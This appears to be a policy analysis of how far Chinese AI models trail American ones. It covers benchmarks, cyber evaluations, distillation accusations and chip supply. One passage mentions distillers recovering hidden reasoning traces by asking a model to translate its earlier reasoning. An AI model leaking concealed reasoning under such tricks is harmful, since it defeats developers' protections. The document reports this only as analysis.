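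V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics test but is 16 or 17 points behind on the two protected ones. Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek trained its model to pass public tests, but V4 is also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which are public. The protected tests are also harder than most of the public ones, so they leave more room for a gap to show.

CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The company had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 98 percent on the school mathematics test, slightly above Mythos Preview's 95, but only 42 percent on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

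### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, it chose the tests, and outsiders can't rerun the private one, so readers may suspect that it picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran V4 on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check its setup. These steps are fairly good evidence against cherry-picking after the fact, but they don't show that CAISI chose the right benchmarks.

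CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, but it ran one test of abstract reasoning and one of cyber skills on V4, compared with three of mathematics. A bad result on the abstract reasoning test can therefore move the total more than a good result on one mathematics test. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks on V4 and estimated the other results with the statistical model. Two months later, it left abstract reasoning out of its study of GLM-5.2, so the change from eight months to six is not a clean measurement of China catching up.

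Testers can also underrate a model by running it badly. CAISI gave every model the same software for taking actions and the same limits on how much text it could process. This makes the comparison fair, but a model that reasons at great length may reach the limit before it finishes. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. An effect of that size could change the estimated gap by some weeks, but it wouldn't reduce an eight-month gap to two months.

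### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called America's commanding lead "gone" and noted that K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models trailed by six to eight months.

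Moonshot's own figures seemed to support this. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 counted 24 of the 35 as tests of vision or of acting as an agent, and found no tests of cyber skills, biology or very long documents. These results are evidence that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but much weaker evidence about everything else.

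scaling01 then worked out the gap in several ways for the same model.

| Measure | Kimi K3's gap |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Epoch index (preliminary score), nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch index, fitted trends | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking, on Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 months |
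| Forward-looking, on the trend of the best Chinese models | 11 months |

Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company whose index combines many tests into a score out of 100. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old, which gives the range in the first row. Agent tasks and short coding problems, the kind of work K3 was good at, make up 58 percent of the index's weight. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

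K3 scored about 155.5 on the Epoch index, between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026. scaling01 calculated this preliminary score from the few results then available, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is near the bottom of that interval, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is at the top. Given the uncertainty in K3's score alone, the gap could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

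The forward-looking rows show the projected time from the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 until a Chinese model matches its estimated score of 161. Moonshot's own trend reaches that score around December 23, 2026, and the trend of the best Chinese models reaches it in March 2027. Both forecasts assume that the trends stay linear, and the second has a 90 percent range of almost nine to more than 14 months after the launch.

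Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, observed that K3's preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the model would not have surprised someone who had extended that line. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thought K3 exceptionally strong on the usual tests but noticed a brittleness that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to those tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, so his impression deserves some caution.

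Results on single skills differ far more than the indexes do. In the front-end coding test that Axios cited, people vote for the better of two web pages. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives K3 a rating of 1,679 on that test, against 1,631 for Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 percent of votes. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39 percent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent.

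The claim that the lead was gone was therefore right about building web pages and wrong about difficult mathematics. It was also wrong about general ability, since even the index most favorable to K3 ranked two American models above it. Axios had a better argument about price, because many customers will accept a slightly weaker model that costs much less. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, noted that K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI company had released new models.

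### Hacking skills

Governments examine cyber skills most closely, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A week after K3's announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code they like, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

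The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 still completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the results show a danger to small, badly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones.

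The testers could run only a few of their usual evaluations on K3, and its overall cyber rating comes from the browser test alone. They also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to see their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the gap in what an ordinary user could do may be smaller.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives broader results for earlier Chinese models. It reports each model's average success on 70 short hacking tasks, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before. On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of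 2025.

Its staff think they may have slightly underestimated the open models because they made no special effort to maximize those models' performance. They also warn that the comparison can't show whether Chinese developers will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Any gap measured against past models has this weakness, since GLM-5.2 could be level with a model from February even if the frontier had since moved further than in any earlier period of the same length.

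Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. One long simulated attack cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and it estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker on a budget might well prefer about 70 attempts with the less capable DeepSeek model to one with Claude. Factories and hospitals also have to weigh capability against price, so a gap of several months is less reassuring to someone who thinks the race is about diffusion, meaning how widely AI is put to use.

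### The long-run record

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If the gap narrows to four months after a strong Chinese release and later widens, that is therefore consistent with past variation. The 14-month maximum also makes it risky to treat the gap as a constant eight months.

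For the period since January 2026, Epoch gives an average lag of four months, but this figure covers open-weight models from any country, so it doesn't continue the earlier series. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A reader who knows only the four-month figure would probably imagine a smaller difference in ability.

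Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trends that scaling01 fitted in July would put Chinese models ahead in late 2027. On Epoch's index, the trend lines never cross. METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the longest tasks they complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, Mozilla used METR's data to put open models about 4.4 months behind in September 2026. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would soon be ahead.

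Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. A more basic reason for doubt is that followers often speed up while copying a known result and slow down as they approach the limit of what anyone knows how to do. A straight line through the catching-up period can't show that change in pace.

### The position in December 2026

Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October and published its weights in early November. The Chinese technology site IT Home printed the company's own comparison in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. It shows K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 on one version of a test and far behind GPT-6 Astra on another. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored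 about 58. On the scientific version, K3.1 Pro scored 38 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.

The same table gives K3.1 Pro 74.7 percent on the browser-exploit benchmark, where government testers had given K3 32 percent. If Moonshot scored the model the same way the testers did, K3.1 Pro had nearly reached the average of the leading American models in July. By then GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent, so the benchmark could no longer measure how far ahead it was.

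Ratings from real use are less favorable. Agent Arena, which IT Home also reports, draws on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave models long tasks. It counts signs such as praise, complaints and failed commands. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

American companies moved ahead again in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and K3.1 Pro 47. In September the best open model had trailed by three points. The gap grew partly because the new American models are considerably better, and partly because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between and Chinese models do worse on some of the new ones.

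The score also depends on how long a model is allowed to think. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest and most expensive setting. One setting lower, it ties with its closest rivals at 62. That makes the order of the American models uncertain, but K3.1 Pro is still 15 points behind them.

Recent estimates in months still disagree. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. He measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved, so his figure does not include the time K3.1 Pro's successors will need to reach Fable 5.2. For cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.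 Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate that the gap may reach nine months if Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models.

Even in cyber, Chinese models don't trail on every test. A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in newly built web applications that no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models, and all the models worked inside A Security's system of four agents, which may have made up for weaknesses in long-range planning.

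All of these figures leave out some of China's best work. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and, according to Bloomberg, claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The company has not published the weights, so a count of open-weight models like Raschka's misses it. The most reasonable reading of the recent measurements is a backward-looking gap of three to seven months, shorter for everyday coding and office work and longer for hacking. The forward-looking gap to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is probably longer, because American scores rose so much in November. If so, and if Chinese companies have no much better unreleased models, Americans have somewhat more time than the usual figures suggest.

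## Separating China's own progress from what it takes from the American frontier

If Chinese developers are a few months behind, the effect of an American pause depends on how they make progress. They will keep improving and take the lead if they rely mainly on their own research, but if they mainly copy American models, they will run out of things to copy and slow down soon after American laboratories do.

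The dependent share is the part of China's AI progress that would disappear if the American frontier stopped moving. This differs from the progress China would lose if it were cut off from American models. Chinese developers without access to Claude and GPT could no longer distill them, but they could still read American papers, hire people with American experience and learn from each new release what is possible. A halt at the frontier might also not slow Chinese progress right away, because developers could go on copying the existing American models until they caught up.

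### Papers and proof that something works

Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and anyone could build on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits Google and OpenAI with many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws (rules for predicting how much a model gains from more compute) and reasoning models.

A laboratory can also help its rivals without publishing anything, just by showing that a result is possible. The rivals can then put their money into finding out how, instead of debating whether to try. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, which scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.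 DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 is a similar case.

DeepSeek might not be building language models without an American example. *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design when ChatGPT came out in 2022. ChatGPT's release led DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models and AGI.

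This channel is hard to measure. SemiAnalysis found that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, the model that many experts think began the era of AI agents. The shorter lag could mean that followers are getting better at reverse engineering, but it could also mean that they are getting better at research.

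Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' results. Epoch AI also says that the leaders copy from the followers. Copying in that direction matters for who wins a race, but it matters less for a pause, because the question there is how much Chinese developers would lose without new American ideas.

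### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The most valuable material is the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers. American companies now hide or summarize these traces, so distillers use tricks to recover them, such as asking the model to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.

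Developers use another model's answers mostly to give their own model a start in a new skill. They then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers are of little direct use at this stage. Much of the disagreement about distillation is about how much of a model's final ability comes from reinforcement learning.

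In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on traces from American commercial models. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, while training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3 percent. On harder problems, the traces raised its score to between 12 and 16 percent, compared with 11 percent for questions and answers alone. A weak model has a lot to gain from a stronger one, so these results are a poor guide to how much a Chinese model already near the frontier would gain.

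Epoch AI tried to estimate the effect of distillation for larger models. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models, using about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97, and 62 percent on hard science questions, against 72. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34 percent on the science questions. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several times over. That would close part of a tenfold gap in compute, but probably not all of it.

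### The American accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the rapid advances of such laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

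Anthropic's counts were far higher by September, when it published Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
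| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and saving exchanges for training. It said Alibaba's staff had used Claude to help build training environments and research model designs. If so, Alibaba was relying on Claude for research help as well as data, and would lose both without access to it.

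On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges to distill American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' main claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation. They thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government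 awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But some evidence of distillation comes from China. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to build training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to train smaller Qwen models. Such papers leave little doubt that distillation happens, but they don't confirm the fake accounts or the totals that Anthropic reported.

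### The Chinese answers

None of the six companies replied to The Next Web about the advisory, and the three that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed a US official's view that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. They told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

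Chinese officials defend distillation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Beijing called it common in the industry, rejected "unfounded accusations" and accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. In August, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory magazine, presented distillation as a legitimate way to keep AI development open.

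ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an exception because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any other company's models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to take the lead. AI Under Heaven adds that ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023. If the company has kept to that ban, comparing its progress with Moonshot's or Alibaba's would be one of the better ways to find out how much distillation helps.

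### What distillation adds

The number of exchanges a company collected doesn't measure how much its models improved. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the American research institute Ai2, tried to estimate the improvement from these counts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Ai2's Olmo 3 model used about 20 billion tokens of similar data, so this was enough to matter. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

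That verdict on DeepSeek is out of date if Anthropic's later figures are right, since 12.1 million exchanges is about 80 times the earlier count. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of this data may be repetitive, though, and Lambert notes that data from a stronger teacher model sometimes makes a model worse.

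Lambert's view of distillation has varied. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought that it probably explained much of how open models kept up, but was becoming less relevant. Six days later he wrote that it was not a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product. By August, in *How distillation is used today*, he argued that its effect was shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounted for more of a model's final performance. He also thought Claude Fable 5 had come out too late for Kimi K3 to gain much from distilling it. K3 followed Fable 5 by only a few weeks, so he is probably right about that pair, even though the advisory lists Fable 5 among Moonshot's sources.

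Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and expects that a complete cut-off would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. When DeepSeek developed R1, it also trained a version from a raw base model using only reinforcement learning, with no reasoning examples to start from. That version was less efficient and a bit odd, but it worked. Beren adds that American laboratories pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could hire their own experts but distill because it is cheaper. Beren's employer, Zyphra, also distills, which gives Beren relevant knowledge but also a stake in the question.

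The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it largely on Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking since Anthropic blocks such requests. K3.1 Pro, released three months later, scored more than twice as high as K3 on the browser-attack test, according to Moonshot's own figures. Moonshot either distilled the skill from a different model or was able to build it itself, and the scores alone don't show which.

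### Theft and returning researchers

Distillation can't reproduce a whole model, but someone who stole a model's trained weights would have everything it can do without paying to train it. The weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, so stealing them is difficult but possible. Secrets about training methods are much easier to steal because, as Helen Toner (2026) pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, such a secret may be a single sentence.

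Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, listed several known thefts. In 2023, a hacker stole information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of economic espionage, largely over secrets about Google's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. None of these cases involved stolen model weights, and Toner did not tie the OpenAI or Mercor thefts to a Chinese developer. The known cases therefore explain little of China's progress, but a successful theft of weights might never become public.

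Researchers who move to China can legally bring methods with them. Epoch AI's evidence suggests this flow is modest. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But headcounts may understate the effect, because one well-placed person can save a laboratory months of failed experiments.

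### What Chinese laboratories have invented

DeepSeek has produced at least two methods that researchers elsewhere take seriously. One of them, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text, so the model needs much less memory for long documents.

Its other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Older methods train a second model to estimate how good each answer is. With GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score, r, becomes

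A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones earn 1 point each while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without a second model.

Epoch AI puts R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Some of that difference comes from good engineering and some from going second. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories are probably only slightly more efficient than American ones.

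Ideas and data also flow from China to the United States. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Inside China, developers build on one another's published work. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, some people in the industry say that DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other companies close the rest of the gap through further training. Sharing work this way makes Chinese developers less directly dependent on American laboratories, but CNAS (2026) warns that it can also spread a capability that one Chinese company has distilled from an American model.

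Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thinks Chinese breakthroughs have mostly made AI models more efficient rather than developed the principles behind them. Liang said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work. Both men have reason to want more support for basic research, but the record since 2022 mostly fits their view. Chatbots, reasoning models and coding agents all took off first at American companies.

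### How large is the dependent share?

Losing distillation would probably cause a setback rather than a lasting slowdown. Suppose distillation lets a developer use a third of the compute it would otherwise need, and that better chips and methods together normally multiply its effective compute by ten each year. Losing distillation would then set the developer back about six months (log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 of a year), after which progress would continue at the old pace. With a fivefold saving, the setback would be a little over eight months. Six months is half of one year's progress but only a sixth of three years' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects a temporary setback, mostly for independent start-ups. The largest distiller Anthropic found was Alibaba, which casts some doubt on the claim that start-ups would be the most affected.

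Losing American ideas would follow the opposite pattern. It would hardly matter for the first few months, while Chinese developers were still working through methods they already knew about, but it would matter more each year if progress came to depend on another change as large as reasoning models.

A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and two-thirds of China's progress over the next year or two will depend on the American frontier. This is a judgement, since the evidence doesn't allow a direct measurement. A share much below a quarter seems unlikely because each major change of direction came from America and Chinese companies went to some trouble to get Claude's answers. But Chinese laboratories also train their own base models, run their own reinforcement learning and publish methods that others use, so a share much above two-thirds seems unlikely too. Toner thought distillation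 was unlikely to be the primary factor, so the upper end is plausible only if American ideas also account for a large part of the progress.

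## Estimating China's computing power

Chinese developers need compute to distill American models, and they would need far more to replace American ideas with their own experiments. Analysts estimate how much they have by adding up the chips they buy legally from foreign companies, make in China, rent in other countries and smuggle in. Aqib Zakaria did this in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, with figures up to early 2026.

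| Source | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Company accounts give fairly good figures for legal purchases. Rental and smuggling are much harder to estimate, and they make up about half of the total.

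The world's stock of leading AI chips came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Zakaria's total would give China roughly 14 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading chips' computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25 percent. The 14 and 5 percent figures for China are compatible because Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors, so anyone quoting a Chinese share needs to say which chips it includes.

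Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips. He estimated that training and running their models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the fleet's capacity is in use, since many chips are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs, and also got 2.8 million. This agreement depends heavily on the 20 percent assumption. His method would give 1.4 million at 40 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent.

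A reader of Zakaria's article pointed out a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If he meant 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only half as many.

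### What chip equivalents hide

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, analysts divide its peak speed by the H100's, usually for 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = peak operations per second / 1,979 trillion

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, so it counts as half an H100. Nvidia's B200 counts as about two and a half. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100.

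Peak speed matters most for training. When a finished model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly and is often idle until the data arrives. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic and fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models. The standard count therefore understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

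The count overstates China's computing power because it leaves out differences in software and networking. Nvidia's programming tools are far more mature than Huawei's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any of them can reach any other at full speed. Huawei planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, but data travelling between distant chips must share links that may be congested. The totals also include chips that have burnt out, and Nvidia does not repair smuggled ones.

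A national total also doesn't show how many chips one laboratory could use together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By that ratio, Colossus 2 holds more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI counted as Chinese-owned at the end of 2025. The Chinese government could try to pool chips that belong to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei, but it would have to take them from paying customers and connect sites that weren't designed to work together.

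### Memory and chipmaking

An AI chip has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, which is difficult. China's leading memory company, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

China has fewer problems making logic dies than memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to Huawei. Those dies would be useless without memory.

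Chinese companies expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026 and estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year.

| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
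| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so its total output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimates put the share at 6 percent at most. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

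More memory would do less each year to help Huawei catch up with Nvidia. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it can produce about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage to shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte, which would leave its total about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei also got ten times China's domestic HBM supply through smuggling that year, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

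Huawei's chips are weak mainly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC has to make fine patterns with repeated exposures on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

Huawei can make up for some of this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The share of good dies is roughly

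yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. If 70 percent of small phone dies of 137 square millimetres work, the same process would yield 18 percent good dies at 665 square millimetres and 35 percent at 400. Huawei used two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip and two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. It gave up speed on each chip, probably so that it could make more of them.

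### A forecast for 2026

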